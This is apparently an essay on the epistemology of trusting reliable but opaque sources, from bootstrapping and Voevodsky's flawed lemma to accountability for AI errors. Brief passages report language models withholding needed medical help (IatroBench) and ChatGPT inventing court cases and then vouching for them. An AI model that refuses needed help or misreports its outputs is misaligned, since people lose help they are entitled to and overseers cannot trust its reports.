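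The oncologist's reasoning depends on the record, so an internalist will also ask why she should believe the record. The philosopher William Alston studied the most general version of this problem, which he called "epistemic circularity", meaning the defense of a source's reliability with premises that come from the same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* presents his main example, in which someone lists many beliefs that came from sense perception, finds that nearly all are true, and infers that perception is reliable. But she had to look, listen or touch again to check those beliefs. The argument is not logically circular, because "perception is reliable" is not one of its premises, but she cannot regard the premises as justified without assuming that perception is reliable.

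Alston thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable and reliabilism is true. The premises would then be justified simply because perception produced them. He also saw that this achieves little. If crystal balls are reliable, their users can likewise establish this from a track record they check by gazing into crystal balls. Because the argument would work equally well for any source, it doesn't help in deciding which sources to trust.

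Jonathan Vogel turned the difficulty into an objection to reliabilism. His character Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. When she sees that it reads "full", she trusts it and believes that the tank is full. She then combines the two beliefs and infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same at many other levels and never checks the tank independently. After many perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable, and so is generalising from many varied cases. A reliabilist therefore seems bound to say that she has learned something, but Vogel thinks it obvious that she hasn't. He calls the procedure bootstrapping.

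Roxanne was certain to find that the gauge matched her belief about the tank every time, because she took that belief from the gauge. A gauge stuck at "full" would have passed as well. The probability of a perfect score is 1 whether the gauge works or is broken, so a perfect score is not evidence for either possibility.

Suppose instead that she uses a dipstick that is always right, and that the gauge shows only "full" or "empty". A gauge that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the dipstick ten times out of ten (0.95 to the power of ten). A gauge that is right half the time has about one chance in a thousand. Ten agreements would therefore be evidence for the good gauge over the bad one, by a factor of about 600.

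A reliabilist can reply to Vogel that bootstrapping is an unreliable way to test gauges, even if each step in it is reliable, because it would rate every gauge as perfectly accurate. This reply looks promising, but it requires judging the whole procedure instead of its steps, and reliabilists do not agree on a rule for when to do that.

Stewart Cohen showed that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, not only reliabilism. Requiring them to know this first, on independent grounds, would avoid the problem, but it seems to leave them knowing nothing. To learn that a source is reliable, they have to know that some of its outputs are true. They must learn that from another source, which they would first have to know to be reliable, and so on. Nobody has endlessly many sources, so they eventually come back to one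 they have already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is no completely satisfactory solution.

Instruments are easier to check than perception as a whole, because drivers can use a dipstick and hospitals can compare the system's verdicts with what surgeons later find. Those checks still depend on eyesight and memory, but so do all our other beliefs about the world. A track record is worthless in the way Roxanne's is only if the answers used to score it come from the source itself, though it is misleading if they come from something that shares the source's errors.

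Suppose the hospital had no surgical findings and scored its system against a second network trained on the same slides. The system is wrong on 50 slides in 1,000. The second network makes the same mistake on 40 of those and is right about everything else. The two will agree on 990 slides, so the hospital will record an accuracy of 99% for a system whose accuracy is 95%. If the shared mistakes all involve inflamed tissue, the record will not show that the system has trouble with it.

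*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes two real examples of this general kind. In one, *Mata v. Avianca*, two American lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid had compared this sort of check to asking a man whether he is honest.

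The other case is IatroBench, which tests whether language models withhold medical help that people need. A language model used as a judge found no such harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful, and its agreement with the physicians was barely better than chance. A developer who relied on this judge alone would have ended up with a far better record than the physicians would have given, though this does not prove that the judge shared the faults of the models it was judging.

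### Deference to language models

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that people can lose understanding by relying on language models, even when the models are reliable. Hila contrasts reliabilist justification with reflective justification, which people have when they understand the grounds on which a claim counts as true. On this view, language models do no more than reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already worked out. Users who accept the answers without the grounds give up understanding, which reduces the "net justifiedness" of their beliefs. If whole societies do this, Hila expects them to produce less reflective knowledge.

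The argument gives good reason to think that understanding is lost, but weaker reason to think that the beliefs are unjustified. Under Hila's own conditions, a rational person who does not understand the grounds for a claim may evaluate the reliability of its source instead, and an oncologist who has studied the test report has done that. Less understanding also does not always mean less justification. If a student replaces her own shaky calculation with the answer of a source she knows to be very accurate, she understands less but has better reason to think the answer is correct. Her justification has fallen only if understanding is part of justification, which is the point in dispute.

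The idea that people worked out the grounds beforehand fits a model summarising a textbook better than one classifying a new biopsy, which nobody has diagnosed before. But Hila's worry about societies has some force in the biopsy case. If hospitals stopped training people to read slides because the model was so good, fewer people could check it independently, and its future record would be harder to trust.

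Karnatak and colleagues ask when a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output, and they distinguish three kinds of deference. Deference is uninformed when users accept an output because that is easiest, informed when they rely on reliable signals they can interpret, and misinformed when the signals are misleading, so that even careful users go wrong.

These categories do not settle the dispute between reliabilists and internalists. Someone who lazily accepts the answers of a very reliable system is a little like Norman. A simple reliabilist will call their beliefs justified, and an internalist will not. The verdicts can be reversed in cases of misinformed deference. If a chatbot displays 99% confidence beside every answer, and a careful user has good but misleading evidence that the figure means something, an internalist may say that the user's beliefs are reasonable,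 whereas a reliabilist will look at how often people who rely on such figures form true beliefs.

Informed deference does not require users to understand how the system reached its output. Karnatak and colleagues give the example of AVA-AI, which uses a collection of reports to answer professionals' questions. When it had about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it was not very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking, without anybody tracing the system's inner workings.

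But Karnatak and colleagues also say that reliance is warranted only if users can inspect and contest the basis of an output. They draw partly on the philosopher Edward Craig, who held that a good informant must be competent and must show some detectable sign that lets others judge whether to rely on what he says. A well-run test with published results is such a sign. Craig's account therefore supports BonJour's demand for evidence of reliability, but it does not by itself show that users must be able to inspect how an output came about.

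## The case that a source's errors must be traceable

In 1991 the mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof of an idea about shapes that Alexander Grothendieck had proposed some years before. Carlos Simpson published a counterexample in 1998, but he could not identify where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013. This case is useful to critics of reliabilism because the counterexample failed to persuade Voevodsky for fifteen years, even though everyone involved was competent and anyone could read the proof.

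### A theorem and its counterexample

Roughly, two shapes have the same homotopy type if each can be stretched and squeezed into the other. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that algebraic structures called strict ∞-groupoids can represent every homotopy type. These structures have objects, arrows between objects, arrows between those arrows, and so on, and the arrows combine according to exact equations. Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that they cannot represent the ordinary sphere, even if one looks only at its features up to dimension three.

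A short calculation shows why. Take two arrows between arrows, a and b. Mathematicians can combine them one after the other, written a ∗ b, or side by side, written a ⊗ b, and the two operations obey an exchange rule: (a ⊗ b) ∗ (c ⊗ d) = (a ∗ c) ⊗ (b ∗ d). Let e be the arrow that changes nothing, and let a and b start and end where e does. Then

a ∗ b = (a ⊗ e) ∗ (e ⊗ b) = (a ∗ e) ⊗ (e ∗ b) = a ⊗ b

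a ∗ b = (e ⊗ a) ∗ (b ⊗ e) = (e ∗ b) ⊗ (a ∗ e) = b ⊗ a

so a ⊗ b and b ⊗ a are exactly equal. On a real sphere a and b can also change places, but only by sliding past each other, and it makes a difference which of them passes in front. That difference is part of the sphere's homotopy type, and the exact equations erase it.

Versions of this argument were already known, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had an answer to one of them. An earlier result by Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins covered only structures in which every arrow has an exact inverse, and Kapranov and Voevodsky used a looser definition. Simpson extended the argument to any reasonable way of turning the structures into spaces, including theirs. His counterexample showed that at least one of three statements in their paper (two propositions and a central corollary) had to be wrong, but it did not show which. nLab's *Simpson's conjecture*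 points out that the corollary could still have been true if the fault lay in the paper's method for deriving a space's features from the algebra.

Voevodsky had helped write the proof. In his lecture slides, *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalled that he and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had an argument that the theorem was false, but no special knowledge of the proof. To an outsider the situation looked symmetrical, and *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* describes it as an error in one paper or the other. In 2012 *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* reached Simpson's conclusion by a different route, but Voevodsky did not give up the theorem until 2013.

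He later blamed two things. Simpson had not found the mistake, so it was unclear which of the two papers contained one. Mathematicians also depend on a system of trust based on reputation, and he and Kapranov were by then highly regarded. Other researchers had doubts and stopped using the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge the two men. This probably made the error harder to find, since people who have stopped using a theorem have little reason to spend months on its proof. *Homotopy hypothesis* (Hadzihasanovic, 2020) quotes Joachim Kock, who worked for several years on a related conjecture and tried hard to understand the paper's ideas but never got deep enough into the proof to see what had gone wrong.

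Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* (2015) counts two known errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky. A colleague relying only on that record would have given each of his papers about a 97% chance of being sound, including those with errors.

In 2017, *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* described Simpson's result as largely accepted but the location of the mistake as still unclear. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced the mistake to a single sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. According to that sentence, a series of elementary moves always leads from one diagram to another, but Hadzihasanovic constructed a case where no such series exists. Simpson's counterexample had left open whether the first half of the original proof, the second half or both were wrong. The bad sentence is in the second half,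 and Hadzihasanovic was able to prove a version of the first. Locating the error made part of the paper usable again, after the counterexample had discouraged people from using any of it.

Voevodsky was able to repair his other known error. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on his earlier work while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. In the process, Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma in a paper from 1992–93 could not be saved as stated. Because he knew which lemma had failed and what the later arguments needed from it, he could look for a replacement. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

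### The objection in steps

Put generally, the objection to relying on a success rate runs like this:

1. Someone with a claim to be heard contradicts one of the source's outputs.
2. The source and the dissenter cannot both be right.
3. The source's success rate summarises earlier cases, so it is the same number whether the source is right or wrong this time.
4. To learn who is wrong and why, people have to examine the steps, inputs and assumptions behind the answers.
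5. If the source is opaque, nobody can examine enough of them.
6. So the success rate does not show which step to repair, or whether the source needs repairing at all.

The third step is correct but easy to overrate, because the rate still bears on who is more likely to be wrong. How far dissent should move anyone's belief is a separate problem. The fourth step conflates learning *that* an output is wrong with learning *why*. People can often do the first without the second. Simpson showed that something was wrong with the theorem without finding the bad sentence, and a second biopsy can contradict a diagnosis without anyone examining the network's inner workings. But a repair requires knowing why the output is wrong, so the conclusion about repair still holds.

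It is also unclear what "traceable" should mean. It could mean that an error can be traced in principle. A proof meets that standard, because each claim in it either follows from what came before or doesn't, so a proof of a false theorem from true premises must contain a bad step. Or it could mean that somebody can find the error in a reasonable time. The published, human-written proof by Kapranov and Voevodsky fails that standard, since finding its bad step took 22 years from Simpson's counterexample.

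The hospital's biopsy system has nearly the opposite problem. Engineers can log all of its multiplications, but the diagnosis can be false even when the arithmetic is correct, so no multiplication is wrong in the way the sentence in Lemma 3.4 is wrong. Anyone who demands that a network's errors be traceable therefore has to say what would count as finding one. It might be a batch of mislabelled training images, or a feature the network relies on and shouldn't. These are reasonable answers, but they make tracing a matter of degree and much less like checking a proof.

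### How much the objection proves

A critic could draw three conclusions from these steps, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The most ambitious conclusion is that a source with untraceable errors never justifies belief. The objection can't establish this by itself, because it applies only when someone disputes an output, and most outputs are never disputed. The critic would also need to show that untraceability is a defect even when everybody agrees, without ruling out reliance on memory, eyesight and lithium. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, accepts nearly everything the critic says about such sources. He agrees that people can't use their understanding of the process to judge when it is failing, how to fix it, or whom to hold accountable. Yet he denies that following its guidance is automatically inappropriate. A child who avoids a hot stove only because her parents told her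 to doesn't get burned, though she may know nothing about heat. Ferreira assumes that the process succeeds, and dissent puts that in doubt, so his argument helps most when nobody has objected.

A more moderate conclusion, that the source justifies belief only until someone dissents, fits the mathematicians who dropped the theorem after 1998, but as a general rule it gives every dissenter a veto. A visitor who glanced at the slide and said "looks fine to me" would remove the oncologist's justification just as surely as the pathologist would. If the rule applies only to weighty dissent, then the loss of justification depends largely on the weight of the dissent, and a source whose errors people can trace may lose its standing in the same way. Lack of traceability matters here mainly because it can prolong the disagreement. If readers had been able to check the disputed lemma in an afternoon,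 Voevodsky would hardly have stayed sure for fifteen years.

The most modest conclusion, and the best supported, is that the source may justify belief, but its success rate can't suggest how to correct its errors. Reliabilists can accept this without changing their view. The success rate can still help engineers judge whether a change has worked.

### Where the fault might be

The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 2019 that deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but that when it doesn't, people have no clue "what went wrong and what should be fixed". The fault might be in the program, the method, or an environment that has changed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) develops these into three classes of error. A program error is a miscalculation, such as one caused by a number too large for the memory set aside for it. A method error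 is a flawed or unsuitable technique or concept, such as the idea that criminality shows in the face. An environmental error occurs when conditions change from those the system was built for.

In the hospital, a rounding fault might have caused the false "malignant" by corrupting one value, the network might have learned to treat inflammation as cancer, or the new scanner might have darkened the image. These faults need very different remedies. If the scanner is the cause, retraining the network on the darkened images could bring the success rate back up but leave the network wrong about every slide from the old machine.

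Pearl's complaint is a little too strong, though, because a track record can help locate the cause of errors if it is broken down by date and scanner, which an overall figure would hide. If the system's errors began in the week the scanner arrived, and only on slides from that scanner, then staff have good reason to suspect the environment before anyone has looked inside the network.

Durán adds that errors of the three classes need not occur independently, which makes them hard to isolate. The philosophers of simulation Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg had already described a severe form of this problem in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010). They argued that when a large climate model disagrees with the data, scientists may be unable to attribute the failure to any one part of it. Modellers have spent years adjusting the parts that represent the ocean,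 the atmosphere and so on to work with each other, so the parts are less separate than they look. Suppose one part makes the simulated world half a degree too warm, and someone has tuned another to make it half a degree too cool. The two errors cancel, so a scientist who corrects only the first makes the whole model worse, and the correction looks like a mistake.

In such a model there may be no single faulty step, because the fault lies partly in how the pieces fit together. A neural network, whose internal numbers all adjust to one another during training, seems likely to be at least as tangled. This supports the modest conclusion, because it gives a further reason to expect that correcting such systems will be hard. But it counts against the ambitious one. If untraceable errors removed all justification, nobody could justifiably believe a climate model's output, however well it had performed,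 and few critics of opaque AI would want to accept that.

Alvarado has to show more than Pearl does, because he is disputing the claim that computational reliabilism justifies belief. He sets out three challenges in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024). One is about the transmission of warrant. If a system is credited as reliable because of good testing, skilled builders or the success of similar methods, something has to carry that credit over to the system's outputs. Another is that "endogenous features", those of the artefact itself, are indispensable to its reliability, which challenges any theory that tries to justify trust from outside the artefact. The remaining challenge, error-related opacity, is the closest to the objection from dissent.

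Opacity about errors is different from opacity about how a program works. Engineers might understand a program's design quite well and still not know where its mistakes arise, how they spread from one part to another, or how many have gone unnoticed. Unnoticed mistakes could do the most damage to reliabilism, because a tally of errors includes only those that someone has found. If the hospital never follows up its "benign" results, the cancers the system missed may not be recorded as errors. People then have reason to doubt the success rate itself, even if no one has dissented.

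An inaccurate count of errors should concern Durán, because several of his reliability indicators are error counts. It need not concern Goldman, who cares whether the source is actually reliable.

### One terrible mistake

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, raised a different objection in a 2020 talk, and Durán sets out to answer it. Humphreys thought a success rate leaves out how bad the errors are. In Durán's illustration, a face recognition system used in forensics has an excellent record of picking out the right suspect, and then it identifies the wrong person. If it had been right 9,999 times before, its success rate would still be 99.99%. Humphreys held that one such error, if egregious enough, is reason to stop regarding the system as reliable. Durán calls these cases "SIS-Errors", for statistically insignificant but serious.

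This is a version of the moderate conclusion, based on a known error rather than only on someone's disagreement. It doesn't depend on traceability, because a system whose steps were all visible could also make one terrible mistake.

A reliabilist can explain part of what Humphreys noticed, because some mistakes are strong evidence about what a system is doing. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but turned out to rely on the snow in the background. Suppose a face recognition system might be comparing faces or might be responding to the lighting. If a system that compares faces would match a small child to a photograph of an old man once in a million cases, and one that responds to lighting would do so once in a thousand, then a single such match multiplies the odds in favour of lighting by 1,000. That match barely changes the system's success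 rate, but it should greatly change what people expect from the system on new photographs.

This argument works only when the kind of mistake reveals something about how the source works. A face recognition system that confuses two men who look like brothers may send an innocent person to prison, but we would expect that mistake from a system that really does compare faces. The harm is a reason to demand more evidence before acting on a match, but it may not be a reason to think the system is less reliable than before. Humphreys gave no test for which errors are serious enough to count. Durán leaves that to the relevant community and insists that the matter is epistemic, not moral, but some of his own examples are persuasive mostly because of the harm involved.

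### Durán's four conditions

Durán agrees that serious errors are a problem for reliabilism. He argues that they occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes four conditions for deciding when to keep, suspend or revise trust.

The first is for errors that happen by chance. A student who understands the material can still slip on one exam question, and an algorithm can have a one-off fault from, say, a corrupted value. Durán calls this "epistemic bad luck" and thinks it need not count against the algorithm's reliability. To check whether an error happened by chance, people run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs, it is very unlikely to be chance.

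His own example of the Ariane 5 rocket shows how little this may settle. The rocket broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software could not convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number, because the value was above the 16-bit limit of 32,767. Engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Nobody can rerun a launch, as one of Durán's reviewers objected, but engineers could rerun the software on the ground. Given the same velocity, it would overflow every time, which would correctly show that the error was systematic but would not give the engineers the information they needed, which was where the error was.

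The test is even weaker for most classifiers. A network with fixed settings normally gives the same answer whenever it gets the same slide, so nearly all of its errors will count as systematic, whatever caused them. People can also apply the test only after they know the output was wrong. If the oncologist reruns the disputed slide and sees "malignant" again, she learns almost nothing about whether that answer is correct.

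Durán's second condition, conditional reliability, applies when the environment changes. A face recognition system may work well on the assumption that faces are uncovered, but that assumption no longer held when people began wearing surgical masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Durán advises temporarily suspending trust in the system, as people do with their own eyes in fog, until the masks come off or somebody installs a method that can handle them.

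The advice is sensible, and it works for masks because anyone can see a mask and the system's designers knew that it needed uncovered faces. But the hospital may not know that the network depends on how dark the cell nuclei look, in which case nobody will think to suspend trust when the new scanner darkens them. Applying this condition takes at least a rudimentary error theory, which people tend to lack with an opaque source.

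The third condition, the anti-defeat clause, deals with trust that was misplaced from the start. It resembles Goldman's requirement about other available processes. A person may go on relying on an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would lead her to give up the belief. Durán applies this to the network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals, where the better indicator would leave out facial traits and draw on social, economic or psychological theories of crime. He also moves Ariane 5 to this condition after conceding the reviewer's point about reruns. The better indicator there requires a guidance system that can handle 64-bit numbers.

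But that indicator looks obvious only because investigators had located the overflow. Before the launch, the engineers had no more reason to single out that conversion than any other operation. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have caught the problem. If that makes the better indicator "available", the engineers were unjustified all along, and so is almost anybody who has skipped a possible check. If it doesn't, the clause had no effect until the investigation was over. Durán also admits that the new indicator may allow a new serious error, and suggests a further clause to deal with that.

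Durán's last condition applies when nobody has thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, which scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged Kathryn as a drug user and "shopper" because her pets' prescriptions were recorded under her name. In such cases, he would give extra authority to debate, testing and cross-checking by the community that uses and studies the system. Kathryn's doctors, for example, could have compared her score with her medical history. Durán thinks that checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system, but that a label as serious as "drug shopper" should be checked.

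Of the four conditions, this one probably handles its own example best. It also comes closest to plain error tracing, because somebody had to notice that the prescriptions were for animals. Until then, the community had a high score and a patient who objected to it, which is the kind of standoff the critics describe.

Durán more or less says that his reply depends on tracing. When a serious error occurs, he writes, the best strategy is to "trace the relationship" between the error and the indicator that failed. He can fairly add that his opponents usually ask for a different kind of tracing. People discovered NarxCare's error involving pets without following its calculation, and they can see that people are wearing masks without looking inside a face recognition system. People can often trace an error to a bad input or a changed condition from outside the system, and that is often enough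 to correct it. His reply therefore gives up the claim that reliability is enough without error tracing, but keeps the claim, more important to him, that it is enough without transparency.

The remaining errors have no visible cause of this sort. Suppose a second biopsy shows that the system's "malignant" was wrong, but the slide was clean, the scanner was calibrated, and nobody can find anything unusual about the tissue. A rerun would only confirm that the error is systematic, and the staff could not apply the two conditions about changed circumstances and better indicators. They could still debate the case, but with little evidence.

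Durán also allows the community to restore trust after a serious error by confirming that the algorithm is reliable. The value of this confirmation depends on what its members check. Voevodsky concluded from his own case that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" when it is hard to check and looks like arguments people already accept. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied his paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed that the key lemma was wrong.

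## The case that the surrounding community must answer for errors

The mathematicians who studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars could have checked the key lemma, but it was nobody's job to do so. This suggests another view, that neither an opaque source nor the person who relies on it needs to be able to trace its errors, provided that some other person or institution can and has a duty to. The oncologist could then trust a system she does not understand, because the hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator would have to find out why it had gone wrong.

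### How scientists depend on one another

The view grew out of work on ordinary scientific collaboration. Large research teams divide their labour, so often no member can vouch for the whole result. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that either only the team knows the result, or each member can know it even though trust in colleagues replaces much of her own evidence. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that nobody has to choose between these options, because a team can hold a belief and an individual can rely on the team for it, much as she would rely on another person.

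Hardwig wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone "who possesses the necessary evidence". If the oncologist trusts the hospital, the hospital trusts the manufacturer, and the manufacturer trusts a contractor who never tested anything, the chain gives her no reason to believe the diagnosis. But an engineer who ran a sound test on 1,000 slides has some evidence for the system's diagnoses, whether or not she understands how it works. Anyone who thinks the chain must end with someone who understands the system needs a separate argument for that.

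Trust also fails when everyone in the chain makes the same mistake. Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) deals with background assumptions that a researcher does not notice, often because her colleagues share them. Criticism from other people is the most likely way to expose these assumptions, so Longino asked what a community needs to respond to criticism. It needs recognised places to publish criticism, members who change their views in response rather than merely tolerate it, and public standards that both sides can appeal to. Intellectual authority must also be equal enough that no view wins because of its holders' status, though Longino later qualified this condition to allow for differences in expertise.

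The dispute over the theorem about homotopy types met only some of these conditions. Simpson could publish his counterexample, and mathematicians have unusually clear standards of proof. But by Voevodsky's own account, his reputation helped protect the theorem. In the hospital, a pathologist who suspects that the system misreads inflamed tissue needs somewhere to report it, someone at the manufacturer who must respond, and an agreed test to settle it. She also needs to be heard even if her success rate is no higher than the machine's. None of this requires anyone to see inside the network, at least until somebody has to decide what to change.

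### Whether opaque AI breaks the chain

Koskinen argues that the surrounding community must answer for errors, starting from a common distinction between trust and reliance. Someone who relies on a rope may be disappointed if it breaks, but only a person she trusts can betray her. Scientists need trust in this stronger sense because they often can't check whether a colleague has been careless or dishonest. They have also long used instruments they don't understand, which caused no special problem because somebody else understood the instruments and could take responsibility for them, as engineers do for a bridge.

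In her view, AI is different when it is essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense, because then not even its developers can know everything relevant to its results. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, so scientists have nobody to trust. This affects value judgements as well as accuracy. Suppose the biopsy system tends to label doubtful tissue "malignant", which leads to more needless operations but fewer missed cancers. A pathologist who did the same could defend or change that trade-off. If the system developed the tendency during training, perhaps nobody chose it or even knows about it.

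Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her system might count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. One version of this idea requires her to be able to notice when something goes wrong. She would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but she could miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen concludes that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of how the use of such systems fits with the trust science needs, but not that scientists should stop using them.

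In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) agrees that science needs trust between people who can take responsibility, but rejects the premise that a person can take full responsibility for a system only if she fully understands how it works inside. He requires only that she can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do that with an opaque system, so someone can still answer for it.

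He gives two counterexamples to the premise. Parents do not fully understand why their three-year-old acts as he does, and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI, yet the parents are usually liable for the damage the child causes. Researchers do not fully understand their own minds either, so the premise would imply that they can't take responsibility for their own results, which is absurd.

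The example of the child is weaker than it looks, because scientists need someone who can vouch for what a system reports, and paying for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. The example of the researcher is better because it concerns scientific claims, though Koskinen had partly anticipated it. A scientist has to offer a public justification that others can examine, but it need not describe how she arrived at the claim. If a mathematician got the idea for a theorem in a dream, her colleagues would still only need to check the proof.

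Koskinen replies that someone must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that people can't guarantee this either. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a brain scan and cite her training and past accuracy, but she can't be sure that nothing else influenced her. He asks developers to ensure that their models are accurate, validated by experts, designed with scientists' help, and monitored and controlled by people. He also wants the outputs to come with explanations that are understandable, plausible, consistent and faithful enough to what the model did. On his view, trust comes in degrees, and AI-based research may deserve somewhat less of it than purely human research.

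The plaques are the only thing the neuroradiologist offers that lets a colleague check this particular diagnosis. Similarly, explanations are the only thing Peters asks of developers that could help much with a single disputed output. Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask, but a developer who meets all his conditions except the one for explanations may still have nothing useful to tell the oncologist about her patient's slide.

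Peters also worries that the premise could let developers deny responsibility for a system just by pointing out that it is opaque. He quotes Koskinen's answer that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for building a tool for which they can't take "informed epistemic responsibility". That answer seems right, and it shows that "answering for" an error can mean different things, since a manufacturer can accept blame and pay compensation for an error it can neither explain nor correct.

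### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Hardwig's chain could still end with AI if AI deserved trust in the way that instruments or experts do. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, deserves neither kind of trust.

Scientists trust some instruments because a physical process connects them to the world. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, which frees others, producing a charge that the device measures. Users need not understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though astronomers of his time did not know how the lenses magnified. Scientists trust other instruments, such as computer simulations, because they know which mathematical principles the instruments' procedures use and when those principles apply. A trained network is a mathematical function,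 so its reliability does not come from a physical link to the tissue, and nobody knows what principles it follows.

Experts have reasons that others can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and referees have approved the proof. Duede calls these higher-order reasons and thinks they count only if good first-order reasons, here the proof itself, support them. Even if a network had reasons, nobody could examine them. In his view, the engineer's test on 1,000 slides would not make up for this, because it offers no way to judge under what conditions the network will fail.

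Voevodsky's faulty lemma supports Duede's view of experts, because its readers had excellent higher-order reasons to believe it. His contrast between networks and telescopes is weaker. Astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes by testing them, and engineers can test networks too. The difference may be how well test results carry over to untested cases. A thermometer that reads correctly at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly read correctly at 25, but a network that is right about two slides may be wrong about a third that looks to a person like a mixture of them. More testing can narrow that difference. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on grounds philosophers have yet to work out.

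### Adding people to the reliable process

Some reliabilists respond by counting the people around a system as part of the process that has to be reliable. Schmidt and Blatt, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, already include the person who reads the output. They add that higher stakes require greater reliability. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but if a mistake would be disastrous, she should check.

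Few users can judge for themselves whether a system is reliable enough, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. Certifiers would need a "construction model" of each system, which describes its main parts, how they work together, the problems its developers foresee, and what the developers have done about them. In their example, police might send a rescue robot into a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's software may come from hundreds of developers, and its radiation map works only for solid objects, so the map could mislead an officer if something else in the room is contaminated. A certifier who knows this can insist that officers learn it in training, but the construction model won't include limitations that the developers haven't discovered.

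Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the human and the AI together as the process. A team achieves complementarity if it makes fewer errors than either member would alone:

error rate of team < min(error rate of human, error rate of AI)

If the hospital's system is wrong on 5% of slides and the pathologist on 20% of the same slides, the two are complementary only if they are wrong on fewer than 5% when working together. A history of complementarity is evidence that the team is reliable, though a team can be reliable without it. Ferrario and colleagues also count staff training, incident reports, audits and clear notice of software updates as reliability indicators. They offer monitoring, escalation (referring difficult cases for further review) and control of updates as a reply to Alvarado's worry about errors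 that nobody can diagnose from outside.

The evidence that adding people improves accuracy is discouraging. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which human–AI teams often beat people working alone but, on average, did not beat the better of the two. On prediction tasks they did significantly worse. A pathologist who reviews every verdict may therefore overrule more correct answers than wrong ones. Where teams do improve on both members, the gain has a price, so the paper defines a net gain:

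net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of resources. If joint review of 1,000 slides took 100 hours and cut the errors from 50 to 40, the hospital would have to decide whether avoiding one error for every ten hours was enough.

This only partly answers Alvarado. Monitoring can reveal that errors are happening, and escalation can bring a doubtful case to someone more experienced. But the paper also says that these measures let people anticipate failures, and people can't do that without some idea of where the system goes wrong.

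In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Smart, James and colleagues accept that a reliable but opaque system can justify belief, but argue that decisions with serious consequences for people also need moral justification. Someone must be accountable for such a decision, and the person it affects must be able to contest it. One example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The prisoner can't argue with the score or add extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore call for a moral "wrapper", a set of human procedures around the program for hearing challenges and holding people to account.

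The suggestion that reliabilism leaves no room for challenges goes too far, since on Goldman's theory a defeater, such as evidence that a score is wrong, removes justification. But a prisoner with such evidence still needs somebody with the power to act on it, and a theory of belief does not provide that person. The people and procedures around a program can also work without anyone locating a fault. A judge who hears about a prisoner's circumstances can set the score aside, but the program will keep giving similar prisoners the same score.

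### What a community can do about a fault nobody can find

The hardest case for the communal view is an error that no one in the community can trace. If the community can only withdraw the system, its duty to answer for errors adds little to what a cautious user could do alone.

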